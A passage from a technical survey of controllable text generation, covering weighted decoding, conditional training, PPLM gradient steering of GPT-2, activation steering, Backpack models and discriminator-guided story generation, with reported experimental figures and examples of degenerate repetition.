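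For the remaining experiments, See and colleagues kept the weight of −3.5 on repeated word pairs and banned the chatbot from reusing content words from its earlier replies or within the same reply. This raised the average score on all eight questions compared with plain beam search. Fluency rose from 3.23 to 3.66, listening from 2.63 to 3.25 and interestingness from 2.35 to 2.96. Part of this gain came from correcting problems caused by beam search. See later pointed out that beam search is a major cause of repetitive and generic text, and that sampling, which the study did not try, might have worked better.

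Penalizing words causes trouble when a sentence needs them. To control question-asking by weighted decoding, the researchers listed question words such as "how", "what", "when" and "who", along with the question mark. A negative weight on the list discouraged questions, but also statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". A positive weight produced "What???????" and "Who? When? How?" The question mark stays on the list after the chatbot uses it, so it gets the bonus again.

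Conditional training handled questions much better, because the label could refer to the whole reply. The share of replies with a question rose from 1.4% to 97.7% as the setting went from 0 to 10. But when See and colleagues switched the repetition control back on, the share at the top setting was only 79.7%. Most questions begin with one of a few common word pairs, such as "do you" and "what is", so a chatbot that asks something every turn soon has to repeat them. With a weight of −3.5, the repetition control divides the odds of completing a used pair by 33.

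The solution was to remove the penalty on repeated pairs from the search and use it afterwards to choose among the finished candidates. The chatbot then asked questions in 99.5% of its replies, while the share of repeated pairs rose from 1.3% to 7.6%.

The most engaging of the 28 chatbots scored 3.07. It controlled repetition by weighted decoding and used conditional training to ask questions in 66% of its replies. Human partners scored 3.31, and the winner of a 2018 competition on the same task scored 3.1 with a larger model and about twelve times as much training text. Without question control, the chatbot scored 2.89, so the gain from asking questions could be due to chance. The best question rate may also be specific to this task, which tells people to get to know each other. Only 12% of workers thought the chatbot with a question in nearly every reply asked too many.

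Current software has the same difficulty with words that need to recur. Most programs for running open models offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for writing code, and asked for data in JSON, a format that repeats brackets, commas and quotation marks. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, but this fell to 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3.

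Hollows also found that the same setting has different effects on different models. The usual penalty divides positive logits by the setting and multiplies negative ones by it, but the position of zero is arbitrary because only the gaps between logits matter. In GPT-2, 17% of the logits of repeated tokens were positive, compared with 95% in the Qwen model. Subtracting a fixed amount, as See and colleagues did, has the same effect wherever zero falls. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) objects that users must retune such penalties by hand for each model and dataset.

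### Tuning several weights together

Several controls conflicted, including those for questions and repetition. Used alone, the repetition weight cut the share of replies with a question from 81% to 49%. Raising the rare-word weight from 0 to 8 also cut that share, from 50% to 27%. Raising relatedness required the extra bans on repetition. The project's code page, ParlAI's *Controllable Dialogue*, lists the full settings for the chatbot with a relatedness weight of 5, which include five repetition weights.

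Those bans improved the chatbot's scores on their own. With the bans added and the relatedness weight at 0, it scored 3.01 for engagingness, against 2.89 with the standard repetition control. For seeming human, it scored 2.73, the highest of any configuration, against 2.50. See and colleagues discovered this after they had built the specificity and question experiments on the standard control, so the best specificity weights they found might have been different with the bans.

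See and colleagues never tested specificity and question control together, for lack of time and money. A full search would have been impractical anyway, since five values for each of the four attributes make 625 combinations, or 62,500 conversations at 100 workers per combination. See called the tuning "a long and laborious process" and compared it with QWOP, a computer game in which the player struggles to keep a runner upright by controlling his leg muscles with four separate keys. In their conference slides, See and colleagues listed the manual search for a good combination as an open problem and called it "painful". Later work such as *ECO Decoding* (2025) changes the weight at each step of a reply instead of fixing it in advance.

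*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets users do the tuning with sliders, as Hafez did. Users can turn a phrase in their prompt, such as "funny", into a slider. The phrase's feature is the difference between a token's log-probability with the phrase in the prompt and without it, so it comes from the language model itself and takes account of the context. The system multiplies each phrase's feature by its slider value and adds up the results.

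Zhang and colleagues tried weights from −10 to 10 on the open model Qwen3-8B. The effect grew until about 3.3 and then levelled off, so they limited the sliders to the range from 0 to 3. Moving a slider one step on a seven-point scale changed the perceived strength of the attribute by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.32 for a numerical instruction in the prompt. In a study with 12 people, users met an average of 3.61 of 4 target preferences with the sliders and 3.31 with ordinary prompts. The sliders improve on See's chatbot because one usable range holds for many different phrases. But these figures measure how strongly an attribute comes through and whether users reached their targets, not how relevance changes as the weight increases.

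Controls can also interfere with each other when no weights are used. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions. Almost any addition to the request, even a word limit, lowered its score. Other models' scores did not drop this way, and the cause is unknown.

### Conditional training against weighted decoding

See and colleagues concluded that conditional training is safer and weighted decoding more widely applicable. Conditional training teaches a model what replies with a given attribute look like, so its output is mostly well formed. Weighted decoding can force any feature into the text, even if everything else about the text gets worse.

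The specificity results allow a closer comparison, because both methods reached similar levels of word rarity. Weighted decoding at its best setting, weight 4, did about as well as conditional training at level 7, with almost the same rarity (0.212 and 0.216), engagingness (2.99 and 3.00) and fluency (3.65 and 3.64). But a poor choice of weight harmed fluency much more than a poor choice of level. Across all the settings that the workers tried, fluency stayed between 3.60 and 3.65 under conditional training but fell as low as 2.67 under weighted decoding.

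Conditional training is safer in this respect, but its range is narrower. It covered rarity scores from 0.148 to 0.246, while weighted decoding covered 0.111 to 0.404, though few people would want the upper end of that. Conditional training also did worse in the side-by-side test of interestingness, winning 56.2% of comparisons at level 7, while weighted decoding won 75.5% at weight 4, where its replies were equally specific. One possible reason is that replies with rare words seldom contain questions in the training data, and conditional training learned this pattern too. The chatbot asked a question in only 17% of its replies at level 7, compared with 46% at weight 4.

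Conditional training failed for two of the four attributes, repetition and relatedness. People in the training conversations rarely repeat themselves, so the model saw too few examples of repetition to learn to avoid it. For relatedness, the researchers labelled each reply with its similarity to the message before it, but the network learned only a very weak connection between the label and the words. Conditional training could control properties of the reply alone, such as a question mark or generally bland wording, but not a relation between the reply and the message. Weighted decoding was therefore the only way to control relatedness, the attribute that matters most for staying on topic, and using it for this made the ratings worse.

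Conditional training requires retraining the model on labelled examples, but it can control a property of the whole reply. Weighted decoding works with an existing model and any score a program can compute for a word, but it slows down generation. See advised using conditional training for simple attributes with plenty of examples, and weighted decoding, with care, for the rest.

Results from a larger model also favoured learned control of style. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) compared conditional training with the gradient method of *Plug and Play Language Models*, using a chat model of 2.7 billion parameters and 217 styles, from "Curious" to "Cowardly". Like weighted decoding, the gradient method steers the model as it writes, but it alters the network's internal activity instead of its word scores. An automatic classifier recognised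 the requested style in 7.1% of replies after conditional training and in 1.7% with the gradient method, where chance is 0.5%. A reply took 1.7 seconds with conditional training and 45.6 seconds with the gradient method. When the choice was only between positive and negative sentiment, the two methods were much closer in relative terms, at 82.2% and 76.7%.

Smith and colleagues also had people chat with their models. When the researchers gave a conditionally trained model a style, people picked the right style from five options 35% of the time, compared with 18% when the model had none. The relevance score was 4.23 out of 5 with a style and 4.20 without, so this kind of steering did not push the replies off topic. The replies did seem less human, scoring 3.77 with a style and 4.10 without.

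By 2026 researchers had moved conditional training into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model that receives each stretch of text together with labels for what it will contain, chosen from a set of 844. The labels steered the model's output more strongly than four methods applied to an existing model of similar size. One of these methods adds a fixed direction to the network's internal activity, and it came close only at strengths where text quality had collapsed. A plain instruction in the prompt had a still stronger effect on an existing model that had been further trained on steered conversations. The new model also has a strength setting, and the researchers tried 12 values of it.

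*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes written instructions as still the dominant way to steer a chat model. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that special input tokens, each trained to stand for one behaviour, controlled models better than written instructions did, and that using the tokens and instructions together worked better still.

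## Plug and Play Language Models: steering GPT-2 with a word list

*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM) introduced the gradient method that Smith and colleagues found slow. A team from Uber, Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built it to steer GPT-2 towards a topic or a sentiment without retraining. For a topic, PPLM needs only a list of words, as weighted decoding does. But while weighted decoding changes only the output probabilities, PPLM changes the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes the text so far. The network then calculates new probabilities from the changed activations.

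The team hoped this would move the whole text towards the topic instead of inserting keywords. But PPLM still has a strength setting, and at high strengths it repeats a listed word over and over. The team also tested plain weighted decoding on the same 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

### How PPLM chooses a word

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. For each token it has processed, every layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses to predict later tokens. PPLM adjusts these keys and values before the model generates each new token.

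It starts by adding up the probabilities of all the listed words and taking the logarithm:

log P(topic) = log Σ P(listed word)

If the list has 1% of the probability, the result is −4.6, and if it has 10%, the result is −2.3. PPLM then computes the gradient g of this number, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored activations would raise it fastest, and takes a step that way:

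ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ΔH is the total change to the store, α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The step size corresponds to the weight in weighted decoding. For topics, PPLM takes three steps per word.

These steps ruin the text if nothing limits them. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, a 2019 Uber blog post by the same team, gives "great great great great great" as an example of what a model may write when the system optimises only for positivity. PPLM therefore includes in the same gradient step a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new word probabilities have moved from the original ones.

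A second safeguard mixes the two sets of probabilities:

P_final(word) ∝ P_new(word)^g · P_original(word)^(1−g)

The mixing exponent g, which the paper writes as γ_gm, is usually 0.9 for topics. An exponent of 1 would use only the new probabilities, and 0 would restore the original model. If the changed activations multiply one word's odds relative to another by 100, an exponent of 0.9 reduces that factor to 63 and an exponent of 0.5 reduces it to 10. PPLM then samples the next word from the ten most probable and carries the changed store over to the next step.

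Weighted decoding can't change the relative odds of two unlisted words in a single step, but PPLM can. When PPLM makes "orbit" more likely, it may also make "NASA" more likely, even if "NASA" is not on the list and neither word has appeared yet.

PPLM, however, pushes some listed words more than others. If the gradient acted directly on the logits, the push on each listed word would be proportional to its current probability. For example, if "sport" had a probability of 0.1% and three technical words had 0.001% each, "sport" would get 97% of the push. Weighted decoding would give all four words the same bonus.

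*PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a reproduction study, tested a list of this kind: "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance". Most of the texts were about sport. When the researchers gave the rarer words more weight inside the sum, the samples became more technical.

### The settings

Plain weighted decoding with a word list has one number to tune. PPLM has several, and *Plug and Play Language Models* used these values:

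| Setting | Topic lists | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Step size (α) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Steps per word | 3 | 10 |
| Gradient exponent (γ) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixing exponent | 0.9, or 0.8 for religion | 0.95 |
| Past tokens whose activations change | 5 | All |
| Texts generated per batch | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum diversity | 0.85 | 0.9 |

The last two rows belong to an optional selection stage. PPLM generates ten texts, discards those whose average of Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 falls below the minimum, and keeps those that score highest for the attribute. The user must also choose the word list and the number of candidate words to sample from.

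A larger step size, more steps per word and a higher mixing exponent all strengthen the control, while a larger KL penalty weakens it. A step size from one experiment is therefore hard to interpret without the other settings.

### From potatoes to "experiment experiment"

The paper shows what happens as the step size grows and everything else stays the same. The prompt is "The potato" and the list has about 50 science words, including "cell", "data", "experiment", "research" and "scientist":

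| Step size | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Potato chips as a popular snack |
| 0.0001 | The plant's origins and nutrients |
| 0.001 | Its uses in food and medicine |
| 0.005 | Its history and how people eat it |
| 0.01 | Researchers find that potatoes can be toxic |
| 0.02 | Scientists identify a gene behind the potato's taste |
| 0.03 | A research team studies the plant's cells |
| 0.04 | Atoms and electrons in the potato's chemical bonds |
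| 0.05 | A sentence about a laboratory, then "experiment" over and over |
| 0.1 | "Experiment" over and over from the eighth word |

At values up to 0.005, the text is ordinary writing about potatoes. From 0.01 to 0.04, it is about science and still readable, but at 0.05 it becomes unreadable. The useful range spans only a factor of four, while the whole series spans a factor of 1,000.

The on-topic texts are inaccurate. At 0.02, for instance, the potato is "a member of the onion family". Steering is probably not the cause, since the almost unsteered text at 0.0001 also misclassifies the potato, placing it in the carrot family.

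Each row shows a single text, so the boundary is less certain than it looks in the table. Elsewhere the paper gives two more samples with the same prompt, topic and step size (0.03). Both collapse, one into "experiment experiment" and the other into "science science". Unless some other setting differed, random choices early in the text were enough to move the boundary.

Two effects probably combine to cause the collapse. Once "experiment" is the most probable listed word, it receives most of the push. Language models also tend to repeat what they have just written, so each "experiment" makes the next one more likely.

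### Remedies for repetition

The team used three remedies besides a smaller step size. The simplest was to stop changing the activations after the first 20 tokens. One of the collapsed samples had begun repeating itself after "A potato chip experiment, or". With early stopping, the text went on to describe an experiment on how easily the body converts food. By that point the text was already about science, so the model could stay on topic without further changes to its activations.

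Another remedy is to change the activations of only the five most recent tokens. PPLM then changes each token's activations at no more than five generation steps, whereas without the limit it would keep changing those of the early tokens until the end of the text. The team found that this limit made topic-controlled passages more fluent. For sentiment, they changed the activations of the whole text.

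The third remedy changes the length of each step. The formula above divides the gradient by a power of its own length. With γ = 1, every step has length α, however weak the gradient. With γ = 1.5, a weak gradient produces a longer step than a strong one. The team wanted a listed word to appear at least once in the passage, not at every position. They therefore divided by the largest gradient length so far, so that a weak gradient produces a short step.

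In the instructions for their *PPLM* code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues similarly suggest correcting repetitive text by reducing the step size, increasing the KL penalty, lowering the mixing exponent or stopping the changes early. Their sample command for "The potato" with a military word list uses a step size of 0.03 and a mixing exponent of 0.99, which steer the text much more strongly than the paper's standard values of 0.01 and 0.9.

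An ICLR Blog Track post tested how four of the settings affect the output. The researchers ran 400 random combinations of settings on 31 pairs of prompts and word lists, generating five 20-token texts per pair. Higher values of all four settings were associated with lower perplexity, but a larger step size and a higher mixing exponent were also associated with more repetition. The researchers concluded that there is a trade-off between fluency and diversity. Repetition itself lowers perplexity, which could explain much of this result.

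### Prompts that do not fit the topic

*Plug and Play Language Models* tested how far PPLM could steer a text by pairing prompts such as "The chicken", "The pizza" and "The lake" with unrelated topics, including religion, politics and computers. This required a step size two or three times the usual value. Such large steps risked making the text collapse, as the science texts about potatoes sometimes had at a step size of 0.03.

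Some of the results fit both the prompt and the topic. Given the prompt "The chicken" and the military list, GPT-2 wrote about a chicken-shaped robot that serves as a killer drone. In other samples, the continuation changed the meaning of the prompt to fit the topic. "The chicken" became "The chickenpox epidemic" for politics and "The chicken-and-egg problem" for computers.

The pizza text for the topic of space uses the word in the wrong sense. It describes a restaurant with "space for an outdoor space space, according to space listings". "Space" is on the list, and a restaurant does have space, so writing about seating was the easiest way to raise the list's probability. The objective measures only the probability of the listed words and does not distinguish outer space from floor space. PPLM's access to the activations does not solve this problem, because the list still determines the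 direction of the gradient.

ICLR Blog Track reports similar trouble with the prompt "The potato" and the military word list. With the settings in the published code, only one of three texts contained a military word, and that text seemed to be more about cooking. After tuning, all three contained military words but had no real connection to potatoes. Counting listed words would have made the tuning look successful.

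The same study found that a prompt could steer the output better than a word list. With a list of 50 machine-learning terms and no prompt, PPLM generated vaguely technical text that was not about machine learning. With the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset." and no list, GPT-2 stayed close to the subject. A list of question words and a question mark produced no questions, as See and colleagues' experience would suggest. However, the prompt "What" with only the question mark on the list produced some good ones.

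The researchers also tried to simplify the generated text with a list of the most common English words. The 1,000 most common words rose from 61% to 79% of the text, but readability improved on two formulas and worsened on two others. The list contained only lower-case forms, so at a large step size the model began its sentences with lower-case letters.

### Topic control against plain weighted decoding

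*Plug and Play Language Models* compared PPLM with a plain weighted-decoding system that multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 before rescaling, which is equivalent to a weight of about 2.4. Each system wrote 420 texts, three for every combination of seven topics and 20 neutral openings such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on". Annotators saw one text from each system and marked which was on topic, or chose "both" or "neither".

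Human annotators judged 35.7% of the weighted-decoding texts and 47.8% of the PPLM texts to be on topic. With so many texts, the 12-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but part of it comes from selection. The PPLM texts were the best three of each batch of ten, while the paper mentions no such selection for weighted decoding. In a separate test of PPLM's components, selection raised the share of on-topic texts from 46.9% to 51.7%. If it also added about five points here, the change to the activations accounts for the other seven.

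The team called weighted decoding a weak baseline, and they reported only this one weight. The results for individual topics show how much that matters. The figures for the unsteered model and PPLM below come from the test of components, so the comparison with weighted decoding is rough:

| Topic | Unsteered | Weighted decoding | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 7.2% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| Religion | 5.2% | 28.3% | 54.2% |
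| Military | 4.4% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Politics | 20.0% | 35.0% | 69.4% |
| Science | 24.4% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Computers | 8.3% | 40.0% | 64.4% |
| Legal | 6.7% | 63.3% | 40.6% |

The same weight had almost no effect on the space texts but brought most of the legal texts on topic. Weighted decoding scored higher than PPLM on two topics, legal and military. With 60 weighted-decoding texts per topic, the military difference could easily be due to chance, but the 23-point legal difference probably is not.

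The unsteered model wrote about legal matters no more often than about space, so the contrast might come from the word lists instead. The space list has only 18 words, most of them uncommon in general writing, such as "galactic" and "asteroid". The legal list has about 130, including everyday words such as "case", "order", "state" and "will". The same weight would have more effect with the legal list because its words start with a much larger share of the probability. The religion list is longer still, but the paper prints its words capitalized. If the system used them in that form, it boosted "Faith" and not "faith", which would help explain the modest result.

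Weighted decoding produced less varied text than the unsteered model, with a Dist-1 of 0.29 against 0.37 and a Dist-2 of 0.72 against 0.79. The paper's summary also lists a lower perplexity for weighted decoding, 32.05 against 39.85, but that figure is doubtful because its perplexities for the seven topics average 42.2. Annotators rated the fluency of its text 3.48 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for PPLM.

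The systems also sampled differently. Weighted decoding drew from the five most probable words and PPLM from the top ten. Sampling from fewer candidates makes text more predictable and less varied even without steering, so the weight did not necessarily cause the loss of diversity.

PPLM did about as well as CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with labels for topics and styles. On five topics, annotators judged 56% of PPLM's texts and 50% of CTRL's to be on topic, which is not a clear difference with only 100 texts each. PPLM did this without any training of its language model, but it generates text slowly. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), a study of a rival method, reported that PPLM took a few hours to write 420 texts, while the rival method took 15 minutes.

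### Sentiment with a classifier

For sentiment, the team replaced the word list with a small classifier that scores text as positive or negative. In weighted decoding, they multiplied each word's probability by the classifier's estimate for the text with that word added, which is Bayes' rule with a weight of 1.

Weighted decoding had no visible effect on sentiment. Annotators found the requested sentiment in 18.9% of its texts, compared with 61.1% of PPLM's texts in the same test and 19.3% of the unsteered model's texts in a separate test. An automatic classifier gave weighted decoding and the unsteered model the same score, 52.2%.

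The classifier averages the model's internal representations over all the text so far. One extra word therefore changes its estimate very little, and a weight of 1 has almost no effect. A larger weight might have worked, as it did for *GeDi*, but the paper reports no other value, so the experiment does not show that weighted decoding cannot control sentiment.

Here too, weighted decoding had a lower perplexity than the unsteered model (31.7 against 42.1) and a lower Dist-1 (0.33 against 0.37). The steering had so little effect that the smaller set of candidate words is the more likely cause of both differences.

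Selection mattered much more for sentiment than for topics:

| Method | Requested sentiment | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, best of ten | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of ten | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For sentiment, choosing the best of ten unsteered texts worked as well as changing the activations, and it did not reduce fluency. GPT-2 often writes something positive or negative by chance, so ten attempts usually include one with the desired sentiment. It rarely writes about a given topic by chance, so selection without steering raised topic relevance only from 11.1% to 15.8%.

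### Words that are not on the list

The team's main argument against weighted decoding is that it cannot make related words outside the list more likely. Uber also attributes PPLM's better results to a coherent shift of topic. As evidence, the team cites a PPLM text about science in which "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". But this is one selected example, and an unsteered model could easily write both words.

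The argument is correct for a single step, but related words may not stay rare over a whole text. Once the system has written "orbit", GPT-2 itself predicts "NASA" with higher probability at later steps, and weighted decoding changes those predictions only by adding the bonus. A few listed words at the start could be enough to bring the text onto the topic.

Yang and Klein came closest to testing this. They used the same seven topics and 20 openings and the same size of GPT-2, and all their systems sampled from the ten most probable words. For each listed word they found a close relative that was not on the list, and they counted how many of these relatives appeared in each text:

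| Method | Related words per text | Dist-1 | Judged on topic | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.22 | 0.35 | 16% | 4.11 |
| Weighted decoding, weight 4 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 49% | 2.50 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.35 | 45% | 4.05 |

Weighted decoding produced fewer related words than no steering at all. This is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems, because the low diversity and fluency of its texts show that many had collapsed. A text that repeats "court court court" has no room for related words. The annotators still judged about half of weighted decoding's texts to be on topic, slightly more than PPLM's, though they compared each system only with Yang and Klein's method, not with the other.

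The weight of 4 came from a search with a different list, on fantasy, and 60 texts per weight:

| Weight | Different listed words per text | Dist-1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.04 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 2.32 | 0.01 | 8.4 |
| 32 | 2.35 | 0.01 | 7.5 |

Yang and Klein carefully tuned the weight on one topic, fantasy. Only a weight of 4 worked, since fantasy words hardly ever appeared at 1 and 2, and the texts consisted mostly of repetition at 8. The same weight failed on other topics, and Dist-1 fell to 0.16 when they used it on the seven main lists.

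Perplexity fell as the fantasy texts broke down, and on the seven main topics it depended heavily on which model was used to measure it. With GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, perplexity was 33.8 for weighted decoding and 37.1 for the unsteered model. With Transformer-XL, it was 7,802 for weighted decoding and 34.1 for the unsteered model.

These results do not settle the argument about related words. They show that weighted decoding fails to add related words when the weight is too high, but a fair test would use a weight that leaves the text intact and count related words separately before and after the first listed word. PPLM's figure of 0.48 does not show how it produces related words, since they could follow from listed words already in the text, as they would in weighted decoding.

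### A gentler push in Backpack models

A later comparison in *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) shows how many listed words PPLM needs to change the topic. The paper introduces a network that gives every word 16 "sense vectors". Each vector makes a fixed set of next words more or less likely, and the network weights the vectors according to context. One vector for "science", for example, makes words such as "replication" and "citation" more likely.

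To steer towards a topic, the researchers find the vectors that make the listed words more likely and multiply those vectors' influence by up to 3.3. These vectors usually make related words more likely too. The extra influence fades as words on the topic appear in the text.

Hewitt and colleagues tested 17 topics and used only the topic's name as the list, such as "arts, culture" or "sports". They generated 500 texts per topic at each setting, and an automatic classifier judged whether each text was on topic. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1, measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing:

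| Method and strength | On topic | Listed words, share of tokens | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unsteered | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| PPLM, step size 0.01 | 8.4% | 0.1% | 0.94 |
| PPLM, 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, 0.05 | 30.3% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| PPLM, 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| PPLM, 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unsteered | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, low | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
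| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, high | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

Raising PPLM's step size from 0.05 to 0.07 improves topic accuracy by about ten points but more than triples the share of tokens that come from the word list. At 0.07, nearly one token in five is a listed word, even though the list has at most three words. At its highest strength, the Backpack model is almost as accurate as PPLM at 0.06, with less than a third as many listed words and twice the MAUVE score.

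PPLM's standard step size of 0.01 worked for the original seven topics but had almost no effect here. This test used a smaller transformer, with 124 million parameters, and far shorter word lists. A step size that works for one model and list may therefore be useless for another.

The test does not show whether the Backpack model did better because it boosted related words or because its steering weakened over time. The test also did not include plain weighted decoding.

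### Changing activations in newer models

Researchers still steer models through their activations, but most no longer compute a gradient for every word. They find a direction in advance, often by taking the average activations for texts with an attribute and subtracting the average for texts without it. While the model writes, they multiply this direction by a strength α and add it to the model's activations.

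Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed this method mathematically for a simplified model in which a single linear layer turns the activations into logits. In that model, adding the direction is the same as weighted decoding. It raises each token's logit by α times a fixed number that reflects how much more likely the token is in texts with the attribute.

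Unlike a yes-or-no word list, this feature gives different tokens different bonuses, so raising the strength α can eventually make a token with a smaller bonus less likely. Suppose two tokens start at 5% each, with features of 1 and 2, and all other tokens have a feature of 0. At a strength of 1, the first token rises to 9.7% and the second to 26%. At a strength of 4, the first has fallen to 1.8% and the second has risen to 98%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall, while the few tokens with the highest feature values take up more and more of the total. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the text so far, so they suggest adapting the strength to each prompt. Experiments with eleven language models supported their predictions.

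PPLM's "experiment experiment" output looks like the same kind of concentration, but PPLM's gradient changes at each step and the theory does not cover this case. In a full transformer, later layers also process the change, so each token's bonus varies with the context.

Steering strength is still limited in larger models. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the steering effect on Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B levelled off as the strength increased, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply beyond the chosen setting. To limit these problems, the researchers rescaled the changed activations to their original overall size and added a repetition penalty.

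Steering can make output less relevant as well as less fluent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured an average topical relevance of 44.0 under activation steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting the model. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Steering matched or exceeded prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them.

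*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. For most of them, steering produced the requested type more reliably than a written instruction did. Increasing the steering strength made the questions fit the type better, but at large values their fluency and format deteriorated.

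## Story generation: pushing a topic while keeping the plot

A story generator steers hundreds or thousands of words in a row, without the user messages that pull a chatbot's conversation back after every sentence or two. Each word it picks becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. If a boost for sea words turns the heroine's father into a sailor in the second paragraph, he has to remain a sailor, or the story contradicts itself.

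Small error rates add up over a long story. Suppose steering makes one word in every thousand damaging, on average. A twenty-word reply then has a 98% chance of containing no damaging words, but a 3,500-word story has only a 3% chance. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) also point out that characters, events and hints accumulate roughly in proportion to a story's length, and each new passage must fit all of them. The effort of staying consistent therefore grows faster than the story.

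A word list can be used to check whether a passage is about the sea, but not to check plot details, such as whether the father was a sailor on the first page. Most researchers who steered stories therefore added some kind of plan to supply the plot.

### PPLM's story skeletons

The simplest plan is a set of sentence openings that the model cannot change. *Plug and Play Language Models* borrows six from an exercise in improvised theatre: "Once upon a time", "Every day", "But, one day", "Because of that", "Until, finally" and "And, ever since then". GPT-2 fills the gap after each opening while PPLM steers its activations. The results look like this:

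| Steering | Story |
|---|---|
| None | A bank clerk ends up collecting cash every day |
| Religion | Satan persecutes a church, which loses its sanctuary and rebuilds it |
| Fantasy | A magician takes a crying girl away, and she ends up in a dream world |
| Space | A little angel is in danger on Mars, and aliens kidnap her |
| Politics | A commentary on gun laws |
| Kitchen | Advice on diet |
| Politics and space | A poor man leaves for space and has to return |

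The unsteered story has the same arc as the steered ones, so the arc comes from the openings and the steering adds the topic. In the politics and kitchen samples, the steering also changes the genre. GPT-2 probably learned the words on those lists mostly from news and advice columns, and it continues in that style even after "Once upon a time".

The openings also imply connections that the model does not always supply. For example, the angel is in danger on Mars and, "because of that", is the only survivor. Steering may not be the cause, since in the unsteered story a customer service representative walks in with a bag of money during a flight.

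Each gap is only about a sentence long, so the text cannot drift far before the next opening. The paper reports no human ratings of the stories and does not vary the steering strength for them. Its potato samples suggest that a weak push would leave the bank clerk in place, while a strong one would fill the gaps with a single listed word, leaving the openings in the right order but no story between them.

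### Cooperative discriminators: learning the weights

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, used no plan at all. They tried to make longer text hold together by adding the scores of four discriminators to those of a recurrent network:

score(continuation) = log P(continuation | context) + Σ λₖ · sₖ(context, continuation)

The first discriminator detects unnatural repetition by measuring how similar each word is to the words just before it. It learns from examples how much repetition is normal in human writing. The second compares each finished sentence with all earlier ones and gives it a low score if it contradicts or restates any of them. The third tests whether the continuation belongs to the given context or to a random one, and the fourth scores word choice.

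The system keeps ten partial continuations. It extends each with the network's ten most probable next words, scores all 100 candidates with the full formula and samples ten to continue. The discriminators score the whole continuation again at each step. Unlike See and colleagues' chatbot, which added a bonus for each related word, this system gives no extra score to a list of them, and such a list may look like repetition.

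Training sets the weights λ, which start out equal. The system writes a continuation, compares its total score with that of the human continuation, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives its own text a log-probability of −60 and the human text −80, while the repetition discriminator gives them −5 and −1. At a weight of 1, the machine's text scores 16 points higher. At a weight of 5, both texts score −85 and the adjustment stops. This replaces a manual search for weights, but equal scores don't guarantee equal quality, and the procedure produces one fixed set of weights for a whole collection of texts.

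Holtzman and colleagues tested the system on novels and hotel reviews. It read five sentences and wrote the next five, and crowdworkers compared the result with the unsteered network's text. They preferred the steered text 47% of the time for novels and the unsteered text 32% of the time. For hotel reviews, the researchers also tried each discriminator alone. The repetition and relevance scores below run from −2 to 2, and positive values favour the steered text:

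| Discriminators | Repetition | Relevance | Steered text better | Steered text worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | +0.63 | +0.37 | 50% | 27% |
| Contradiction only | +0.01 | +0.05 | 39% | 41% |
| Relevance only | −0.19 | +0.10 | 36% | 42% |
| Word choice only | +0.11 | +0.20 | 38% | 38% |
| All four | +0.23 | +0.19 | 47% | 34% |

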